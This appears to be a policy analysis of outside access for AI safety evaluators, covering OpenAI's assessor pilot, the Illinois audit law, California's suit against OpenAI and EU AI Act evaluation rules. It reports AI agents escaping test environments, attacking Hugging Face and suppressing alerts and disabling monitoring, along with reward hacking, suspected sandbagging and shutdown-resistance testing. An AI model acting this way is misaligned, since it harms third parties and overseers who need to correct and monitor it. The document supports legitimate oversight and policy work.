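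The run is a reasonable place to start. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for, which is the kind of incentive the first claim is about. The table shows what Apollo could do with each claim if it received only the run's checkpoints, transcripts, rewards and monitoring records.

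| Claim | What Apollo could test | What would remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training incentives | Whether rewards in this run favoured subversion, and whether it became more common from one checkpoint to the next | Earlier and later stages of training; other models |
| 2. Evaluations and red-teaming | Whether Apollo's own tests provoke subversion in this run's checkpoints | The finished model, if training continues; other models |
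| 3. Internal use | Nothing directly | What models did while OpenAI's staff used them |
| 4. Detectable reasoning | Whether monitors notice subversive reasoning in this run's transcripts | Whether monitors notice it in everyday use |

Apollo could find serious problems even with this material. One clear case in which the run rewarded subversion would disprove the first claim, and one successful provocation would disprove the second. Finding no problems would mean much less, because three of the claims concern training, testing or monitoring in general, and a single run can't establish them for OpenAI's other models. Apollo couldn't test the third claim at all, because a transcript from training is not a record of internal use. That claim is arguably of most practical concern, since a model used internally can do harm before anyone outside has tested it.

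Nightingale, Sydney Von Arx's group, was more critical. In its memo, it called the access "insufficient" for what Apollo has to assess and said Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports this concern. Nightingale is probably right with respect to the four claims as OpenAI worded them. Apollo might still reach a firm and useful conclusion about the incentives in one run, provided it did not present this as a verdict on the company.

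The effect of the limit depends on whether it applies to the first stage or to the whole pilot. Chen spoke of "initial" access, and the first stage deals with training, so starting with one large run would be defensible if other records followed. Meinke wrote of the "full scope", and if the limit does cover the whole pilot, Apollo would lack the material for much of its second report. Even for a first stage, one model is less than OpenAI announced in November, when it promised access to "selected public and unreleased models". The run also appears to be the one OpenAI assigned to METR. Two teams can usefully check each other's work on one run, but the programme would then cover less of the company than one would expect from four separate agreements.

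The disagreement probably comes from the terms themselves. UA.News reports that the agreement limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. Listing the claims does not settle which models and periods will count as evidence for them. OpenAI could agree to an assessment of whether "training" incentivises subversion with one training run in mind, while Apollo expected several. A schedule of models and records for each claim, attached before the work began, would have revealed the difference in November.

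Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI rejected something essential or had not yet answered. A list of each request and its outcome, like the one Transluce will publish, would have resolved much of this uncertainty. It might also have damaged relations less than an accusation on social media, since OpenAI would have known the list was coming.

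Apollo could at least make the complaint. In its announcement, it calls OpenAI's agreement to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot, and names these "meta-transparency" rights. Without them, the public might have learned about the problem only from a vague sentence in the final report, or not at all. Chen's reply shows a drawback of using the right, because OpenAI treated a public statement about access as pressure in a negotiation. It may well have been pressure, but an assessor who waits until talks are over can no longer use the criticism to obtain the evidence it needs, so the right is more useful during the work than after it. The talks were still open on December 5, and neither side had given a date for Apollo's final report.

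### The comparison with employee-level access

METR's October proposal gives a fairly precise standard for employee-level access, which should ideally include the training code and the company's simulation tools. None of the terms in the first table clearly meets it. An employee who finds something odd in one model can usually look at another, ask a colleague, and search old messages for an explanation. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

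The limited breadth affects how assessors can interpret some findings. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gave the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown. A good score could mean that the model accepts shutdown, or that the developer trained it to do well on that test. According to Steidley, an assessor can tell the difference only with access that developers are reluctant to give, including access to training data and evaluation logs. Apollo is due to receive relevant training data, so it might be able to tell the difference for the run in its scope, but not for a model outside it.

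thezvi identifies a gap that deeper access would not fill. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was one of the main jobs Dario Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators. METR could have every file from the reinforcement learning run and still not know whether OpenAI's managers followed their own rules when they decided to continue it.

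The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mikita Balesni wrote that during his last week at the company, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements to access and scope. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers have a personal dispute with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about their judgment of its motives. Balesni's account of the negotiations is more specific, and the December dispute makes it easier to believe.

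Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI tells critics that embedded evaluation lacks standards, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. But Altman's pledge was for employee-level access, and Anthropic had given METR roughly that a month earlier. The lack of an industry standard helps explain why the four agreements differ, but it is a weaker explanation for why none of them meets the pledge.

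Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, since a team that reviews tests doesn't need the same files as a team that reads a model's internals. There is less reason for the disclosure rules to differ. OpenAI could let all four assessors list the requests it declined, and could send all their full reports to the Safety and Security Committee, without giving anyone access to another model.

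Transluce's next assessment will be an early test of the promise to deepen access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin this follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. It would include more models, deeper access to the alignment tests, and information on how the results of those tests affect decisions to release a model. That information would bring an outsider closer to checking OpenAI's conduct than anything in the first phase did.

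## Illinois requires an annual audit

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to set their own terms for outside assessors because no American law required them to admit any. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. That month, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

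### Who owes an audit, and what it covers

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both thresholds are fixed, whereas Brundage and colleagues define the frontier relative to the best current systems. A start-up with little revenue could therefore build one of the world's most capable models without having to be audited.

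The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Its requirement to publish and follow a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to examine.

The audit checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Its main requirement is a framework describing how the developer handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around its overseers. Section 10 also requires developers to publish reports on new models and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves death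 or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework need not cover serious failures that fall below that level.

Some law firms' summaries make the audit sound broader than it is. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations", but the auditor does not have to check the duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which suggests that the auditor tests models. The Act requires an audit of compliance, mostly with a framework that the developer writes itself. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety,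 so a developer that commits to little can pass if it meets those commitments.

The ban on false statements might lead an auditor to test models anyway. Suppose a developer states publicly that its model cannot give expert help with a biological weapon. The auditor has to report whether the developer complied with Section 10, including this ban, and the most direct way to check the claim is to test the model. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an auditor could check only that the developer had run sensible tests of its own.

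### Competence and independence

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large consultancy that hires specialists would easily meet this requirement, but a new group of excellent researchers might not, because it has little record as an employer. The Act doesn't require a state body to approve auditors, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent.

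A developer and its auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group that helps companies adopt Claude. Accenture could probably still audit Anthropic if the term means shares or loans, but probably not if it covers any commercial stake in the other's success. The researchers who wrote to the companies in September 2026 asked for a ban on significant commercial business between evaluator and developer, which would have settled the question. The Act does at least require the auditor to describe its conflicts of interest in the report.

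### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act's examples are on-site review, confidentiality requirements, and limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials. These resemble the conditions of OpenAI's monitoring review.

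On-site review is a sensible way to address concerns about leaks. Limits on notes could do more harm, because an auditor without a record can't easily defend a disputed finding a year later. The Act doesn't require the protocols to be proportionate to the risk, so the developer could apply the same restrictions to a staff training manual as to model weights.

The word "materials" clearly covers documents and logs, and arguably a model that the auditor can query, but it fits interviews poorly, and Section 10 doesn't mention interviews. The Act's whistleblower rules protect certain safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities, or to people with the relevant authority inside the company, but they don't cover reports to the auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor more than the company wanted would have to rely on some other law for protection, and the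 dismissals at OpenAI showed how much such protection could matter.

The table sets out who sees what under Section 10.

| Material | Auditor | State of Illinois | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal records | Whatever is "reasonably necessary", subject to security protocols | Summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing |
| Safety framework and reports on new models | Unredacted versions | Published versions | Published versions |
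| Audit report | Full text, as its author | Redacted copy | Redacted copy and a high-level summary |

### Who decides what is "reasonably necessary"

Section 10 does not assign anyone to settle disagreements about access. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review test results before staff use a new model extensively. The auditor asks for the committee's minutes and the internal messages from the week of the review. The developer supplies the minutes, which show that the committee approved the model, but says the messages are unnecessary. The auditor suspects that staff had already been using the model for a month.

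The developer has the messages, so in practice it decides first whether to share them. The auditor's best response to a refusal is probably to put it in the report. The report must describe material deviations from the requirements of Section 10, which include giving the auditor access. An auditor who thinks the refusal was unjustified can list it as a violation and explain what could not be verified as a result. Transluce has a similar right to report requests that OpenAI refuses, but this one comes from a statute. The lead auditor can also decline to certify the results.

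The Illinois attorney general could then go to court. The Act sets penalties for failing to have an audit performed "as required", but does not list refusing access as a separate offence. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials does not meet the requirement, and a judge would have to decide which materials were necessary. The auditor can't bring this case, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties and the Act creates no private right to sue.

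That route is slow, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the Act covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one audit at their second level of assurance costs about the same amount. The developer may worry more about a published report that accuses it of withholding records. But the developer chooses next year's auditor, so an auditor who wants the work has a reason to accept the minutes and say nothing.

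### Auditing standards that do not yet exist

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act does not define. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is an established name for the rules on auditing financial statements. The Illinois General Assembly has used the term in another bill, on municipalities, which lists it with "generally accepted accounting principles" among its definitions. No rules for auditing frontier AI are as widely accepted. According to the blog anintent, the technology trade association NetChoice testified that the Act therefore creates "an impossible compliance burden".

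Much of what the accountants' standards require could carry over to an AI audit, so "impossible" seems too strong. Auditors have to be independent, plan their work, gather enough evidence for their conclusions, and document the work so that another experienced auditor could follow it. An auditor can use those rules to check that a framework covers all ten subjects and that the developer carried out the tests it promised. The documentation rule could conflict with the developer's power to restrict notes and copies, and the Act doesn't specify which takes precedence.

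The accountants' standards are much less help with technical judgments. They don't specify how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough, or how to judge whether a monitor that misses one attack in ten is working as the developer promised. The voluntary AEF-1 standard covers evaluators' working conditions, and Brundage and colleagues' levels describe how far to trust an audit. An auditor could treat either as "best practice", but another could choose differently and still claim to follow the law.

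These choices affect the verdict because the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model before extensive internal use, but tests only 19 out of 20. That is 95% compliance by count, but the untested model could be a minor update or the most capable model the company has trained. A financial auditor would ask whether an error was large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The nearest equivalent here is whether the lapse could have allowed a catastrophe, and competent auditors could easily disagree about that.

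Until the field agrees on a method, the developer can look for an auditor whose method suits it. The state's emergency management agency must report on the law every year from 2029 and may recommend changes, but by then developers will have had a year to establish their own practices. Those practices could become the "generally accepted" standards by default.

### What the state may see

The auditor's report must state whether the developer complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. It must also describe the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

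The developer may redact the report only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. "Confidential business information" is a ground for imposing security protocols on the auditor, but not for redaction. A developer may therefore forbid an auditor to copy a confidential business plan, but it may redact the report's discussion of that plan only if one of the redaction grounds applies. The developer must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

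The Act gives the auditor no right to challenge a redaction or to publish anything on its own. METR has better terms at Anthropic in this respect, because it can dispute redactions in public. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a published report doesn't comply with the Act, but would first have to suspect an improper redaction without seeing the redacted text.

DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, and the law's text supports this. The agency and the attorney general can request access to the report, but only "with redactions". They already receive a redacted copy, so a request adds little unless it lets them insist on only necessary redactions where the developer had applied the looser "appropriate" standard.

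The Act also exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, along with any of the auditor's notes and working papers that reach them. The legislature evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold these documents. A developer could hand them over voluntarily. The state could also use an investigative power under another law, since the Act preserves existing rights and remedies, or ask a court for them during a lawsuit. The state can't demand the full report merely because an audit took place, but it may be able to get it on other legal grounds.

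The report should still exist by then, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. If that phrase covers any of the company's frontier models, the period will last about as long as the company stays in the business. The working papers are less likely to survive, because the Act sets no period for keeping them and the developer may forbid the auditor to retain materials.

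### California, New York and federal law

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Illinois added the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent duty in either other state, so neither state's law sets an auditor's access or scope.

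Two other California proposals would have given someone besides the developer a say in who counts as an auditor, which Illinois largely leaves to the market. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state.

A federal law could eventually replace much of the Illinois regime. The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and that also cover the developer's reporting of safety incidents, which the Illinois audit leaves out. The White House Accord would presumably fail this test, because it is voluntary and has no details on how an audit should work. Congress could still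 override state law without meeting these conditions.

### Audit findings in court

An Illinois audit report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. The Act doesn't limit the purposes for which the attorney general may use it. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework, and failing to comply is one of the violations that carry a penalty. An auditor who reports a material deviation has therefore given the attorney general the outline of a case. Everyone else can read the public copy. Injured people can't sue under the Act, but they could cite the report in an ordinary negligence claim, and a criminal prosecutor could use it to decide what to investigate.

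California is suing a developer without having an audit law. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, uses two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, to accuse OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public through the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. In Illinois, an auditor would have to ask about such a promise every year.

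The complaint appears to draw on the outside review of the attack, at least indirectly. According to Headwaters Wire, it describes around 1,200 agents on a message board, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face, the same figures that Wijk and colleagues published in August. The state could instead have taken them from OpenAI's own account, which also used the reviewers' findings. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint draws more directly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI cites the publication of independent reports as evidence that it has been transparent.

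In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

California had more trouble getting records that OpenAI had not already chosen to share. It served an investigative subpoena on September 30. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has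 briefed the attorney general's office several times. Either way, the subpoena did not quickly produce the documents the state wanted.

The lawsuit may produce more of them. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling first.

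Two unpublished documents from the summer would be obvious targets for the state, the private version of the Hugging Face report and the full report on OpenAI's internal monitoring. The monitoring report may be more useful because it details the system's weaknesses as they stood about a week after the main attack ended. A confidentiality clause doesn't normally stop a court from ordering a party to produce a document, although the judge can restrict who sees it. OpenAI let the reviewers in to find weaknesses it could repair, but their findings might now help the state prove that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

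This would be fair to the public, which has an interest in knowing whether OpenAI kept its promises. But it could also make the next review worse, because a company that expects its auditor's report to reach a court has reason to ask for a shorter report or an oral briefing, or to invite no auditor. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry in August, before California sued.

Illinois developers won't be able to avoid an audit by not inviting an auditor, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory if the state intends to use the results. A developer can still make the audit less revealing by interpreting "reasonably necessary" narrowly or forbidding notes. It can also promise less in its framework, which leaves the auditor fewer deviations to find. The Act allows this if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

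## The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Illinois lets a developer choose its own auditor and decide first what the auditor may see. The European Commission can make both decisions itself. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent, and the Act allows it to fine a developer that refuses access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules. They entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, about a week after the evaluation power took effect.

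Before that, the Commission could only ask developers for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

### From a question to a fine

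The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in late July 2026, gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The Commission may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information the developer supplied under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the EU, from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation of systemic risks, but the Commission can act without one.

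CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, argues that access to a model should be a last resort. This is a fair reading of the first ground, which requires the Commission to ask for information first, but the second ground has no such condition.

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its monitors catch nearly every attempt by an agent to leave a test environment, and offers a two-page summary as evidence. The AI Office asks for the underlying results, receives another summary, and concludes that the information is insufficient. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need the Board's approval. It may also invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards, which could resolve the matter if the developer brings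 the missing results. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI, wanted this dialogue to be compulsory before any request for access, but it is still optional.

If the AI Office is not satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusal. The decision must also specify the technical means, tools and components the developer must provide, and the conditions of access.

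The Commission may also set minimum speeds. An evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts. These take half an hour at 1,000 a minute, but twelve and a half days at 100 an hour. A developer could therefore obstruct the test by offering a slow connection, without refusing anything. The implementing regulation requires developers to make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation.

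The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas Illinois can demand at most $1 million for a first violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. It must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. A request for access restarts this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

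A developer can also challenge an access decision in the EU's courts. But filing a case does not automatically suspend the decision, so the developer would have to persuade a judge to suspend it before the deadline passed. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained during the consultation on the draft rules that developers had no way to contest the terms before complying, and the final text did not add a way to do so.

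Under Article 92, the Commission needs the developer to provide access to a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate power, in Article 75a, to inspect premises and interview people. This power applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Whether officials can inspect a company's premises may therefore depend on whether they are investigating a model or a system built on it.

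### What the Commission may ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which software sends queries to a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the much more specific implementing regulation, access may extend to internal interfaces, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. It may include every level of access that the developer gives its employees, and may go beyond them.

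This last addition is sensible, because if employees' access were the ceiling, a developer could limit the Commission's access by limiting its own staff's. AI & Partners had objected that the draft's reference to employees would produce a different standard at each company, and proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". That is a weaker limit, because access can be appropriate to a purpose and still go further than the purpose requires. For instance, an evaluator testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks could reasonably use the weights, even though querying a version without safety training might answer the question.

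Other rules may narrow the difference. Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary", and EU institutions have a general duty to act proportionately. A court would probably expect the Commission to explain why shallower access was not enough, particularly if it requested model weights. The Code of Practice would not settle the point, because Article 92 is a separate legal power. The Code's wording on access for outside evaluators is also open to interpretation.

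BSA wanted the Commission to drop weights from the list. It argued that regulators elsewhere require developers to guard their weights, that anyone who holds them can adapt the model for other uses, and that governments with weaker security might make the same demand. It suggested testing models through a controlled interface or in a secure environment that stays in the developer's custody. The regulation permits the second option, because it allows access to weights but does not require the developer to send the Commission a copy. However, the Commission sets the conditions, and the regulation does not require it to choose the safest arrangement.

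In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) defends the Commission's access to weights and infrastructure on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. He cites METR's evaluation of o3, in which METR could not rule out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The example supports deeper access than METR had, but METR mainly lacked information about the model, including its reasoning, which a developer can supply without giving access to the weights. Tests that suppress a model's awareness of being tested make a stronger case for access to weights, because they require changes to the model's internal activations.

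Such tests are also why the Commission might need to "modify" a system's state. BSA feared that this word would let officials alter a model while customers were using it, and wanted to limit the power to inspection. Testing a separate copy would address this concern, and a developer could ask for that as a condition of access.

The final regulation does not settle whether a developer must provide access to hosting infrastructure it does not control. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies and may have no right to give officials access to them. If a developer has published its model's weights, thousands of other parties may be running the model on their own machines. BSA asked the Commission to limit the access duty to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls, but the regulation still refers to the infrastructure "used for hosting" the model.

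The Commission's power to question staff is weaker than its power to examine models. Article 92 provides for access to a model, but neither it nor the implementing regulation mentions staff interviews. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and meet company representatives in a structured dialogue, but evaluators might never speak to an engineer who knows why the company ignored an alarm. The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool, but it relies on staff choosing to come forward.

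### The order to stop logging

Developers normally log who uses their systems and what those users do. The Commission may order a developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators do, but only "to the extent necessary" to keep the evaluation reliable and confidential.

Without the order, a developer could read the Commission's questions in its logs. If the Commission were checking whether a model will help design a nerve agent, the developer could train the model to refuse those particular questions. It might also learn which suspicion prompted the evaluation and prepare its answers. Uuk calls the power proportionate for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for private auditors.

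The developer could also use these logs to check whether the evaluators stayed within their stated purpose, and BSA objects that the order removes this ability. Suppose the decision concerns one model's hacking ability, but an evaluator also opens the training data of an unreleased model or copies unrelated source code. The developer could prove this with its logs on, but might not even suspect it if they were off.

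CCIA Europe also objects on security grounds. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models against cyberattack, and logs are one of the main ways to detect an intruder. If somebody stole an evaluator's password during an unlogged evaluation, the developer might not notice the intrusion.

The phrase "to the extent necessary" should limit the order. The Commission needs to hide its queries and the model's answers, but it rarely needs to hide that someone exported a large file or which account did so. A developer could keep records of exports and the accounts responsible without learning much about the test. BSA proposes a logging protocol that both sides agree on, and CCIA Europe prefers a controlled environment that keeps logs. Either would be compatible with the final text, but the Commission doesn't have to accept one.

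The regulation also does not require the Commission to keep its own log. If the Commission did keep one, the developer might have trouble obtaining it, since the right to see the Commission's file excludes internal documents. A court could still order the Commission to produce the log, but the developer would need some reason to ask for it. There is a good reason to let developers in Illinois restrict the auditor's notes, and to let the EU regulator restrict the developer's records, but both rules give one side control over evidence that the other would need in a dispute.

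### Experts who act for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It normally chooses them after a public call and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly. It can also use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any AI provider. It must examine at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Uuk compares this with the EU's medicines agency, which bars experts who were employed in the industry in the previous three years, and its food safety agency, which asks experts to declare five years of interests. He also notes that focusing on contracts can miss research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards.

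The 12-month period is short, but a strict bar would be hard to apply at present. It would exclude several of the teams with the most relevant experience, because METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Accenture's Faculty all had recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic by late 2026. The regulation avoids this by requiring the Commission to consider contracts but not to exclude evaluators who have them. The Commission could appoint METR to examine a Google model, or even an Anthropic one, if it judged the connection acceptable. Uuk proposed leniency until August 2028, then automatic exclusion of anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. This seems a better balance, since it would give the field time to train evaluators without making the leniency permanent.

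The final regulation also has no rules on what experts do after an appointment. Uuk wanted to ban them from working for AI developers for 12 months, because the prospect of a job could lead them to soften their reports. But outside lawyers and technical advisers who read the Commission's unredacted file for an accused developer must tell the Commission if they join that developer or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends.

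Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. They also have the EU's general duty of professional secrecy, which continues after the work ends. CCIA Europe worried that one expert might evaluate several competing developers and carry secrets between them. The regulation does not prohibit an expert from evaluating competitors, but the Commission takes earlier appointments into account when it assesses independence.

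A developer may submit "reasoned observations" if it believes that an expert lacks the required competence or independence, but it cannot veto the expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, which is a high standard for a company that may know only part of the expert's history. The clause cites the wrong paragraph for the observations, but a court would presumably overlook the error.

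### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft in March 2026 and took comments until April 9. The final text differs from the draft on several points that commenters raised.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for access | A list of possible kinds of access | The same kinds, but "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
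| Contents of an access decision | Technical means, components and conditions | Also tools and a time limit |
| Logging | Developer may have to "disable and remove" it | Developer may have to "disable" it |
| Objections to experts | No formal route | Reasoned observations, without a veto |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Compromised experts | No rule on dismissal | Commission may dismiss them |
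| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Closed cases | Commission may reopen them "at any time" | Those words removed; examples of reasons given |

The change to the logging clause is small but useful, because a disabled logging system can be switched back on, whereas a developer ordered to remove one might have to dismantle part of its security and rebuild it afterwards. Developers also gained time and some procedural protection, but the final text does not grant CCIA Europe's request for at least four weeks to reply or BSA's request for a right to an oral hearing. It keeps the 50-page limit on written replies. It also keeps the Commission's power to order urgent measures before a case formally opens, which CCIA Europe thinks the AI Act does not authorise for general-purpose models.

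Uuk made requests that the Commission did not adopt, including published summaries of each evaluation and a rule on how long evaluations should last. The public may therefore learn less from a Commission evaluation than from METR's work inside Anthropic, which produced a public report.

### Information requests, but no announced evaluation

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, but it had used its power to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq dates them to August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that about ten companies received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną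 inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than thirty received the copyright questions.

The safety questions covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how these evaluations should work. On November 6 it followed up with specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said these did not give the Commission an overall view and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

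Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. Incomplete answers to those requests could give the Commission its first ground for an evaluation.

It is less certain that the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some experts think it does not apply. A Commission official thought it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This matters for evaluations because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. If those experts are right, the Commission could have the power to demand the weights of a public chatbot but not those of the research model.

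The AI Office is also still working out what counts as good access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation. Topics include what access evaluators should have, how to settle disputes when the scope needs to grow, and on what grounds a developer may redact a report. The workshop is not specifically about Article 92, but its conclusions could influence what the Commission and the courts later regard as "appropriate" access.

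### Documents found by chance: Dow Benelux

An evaluation can also have an aim not stated in the access decision. No court has considered this under the AI Act. The nearest European precedents come from competition law, where Commission officials inspect companies' offices for evidence of cartels and other abuses. A decision ordering such an inspection must state its purpose, as must an access decision under Article 92.

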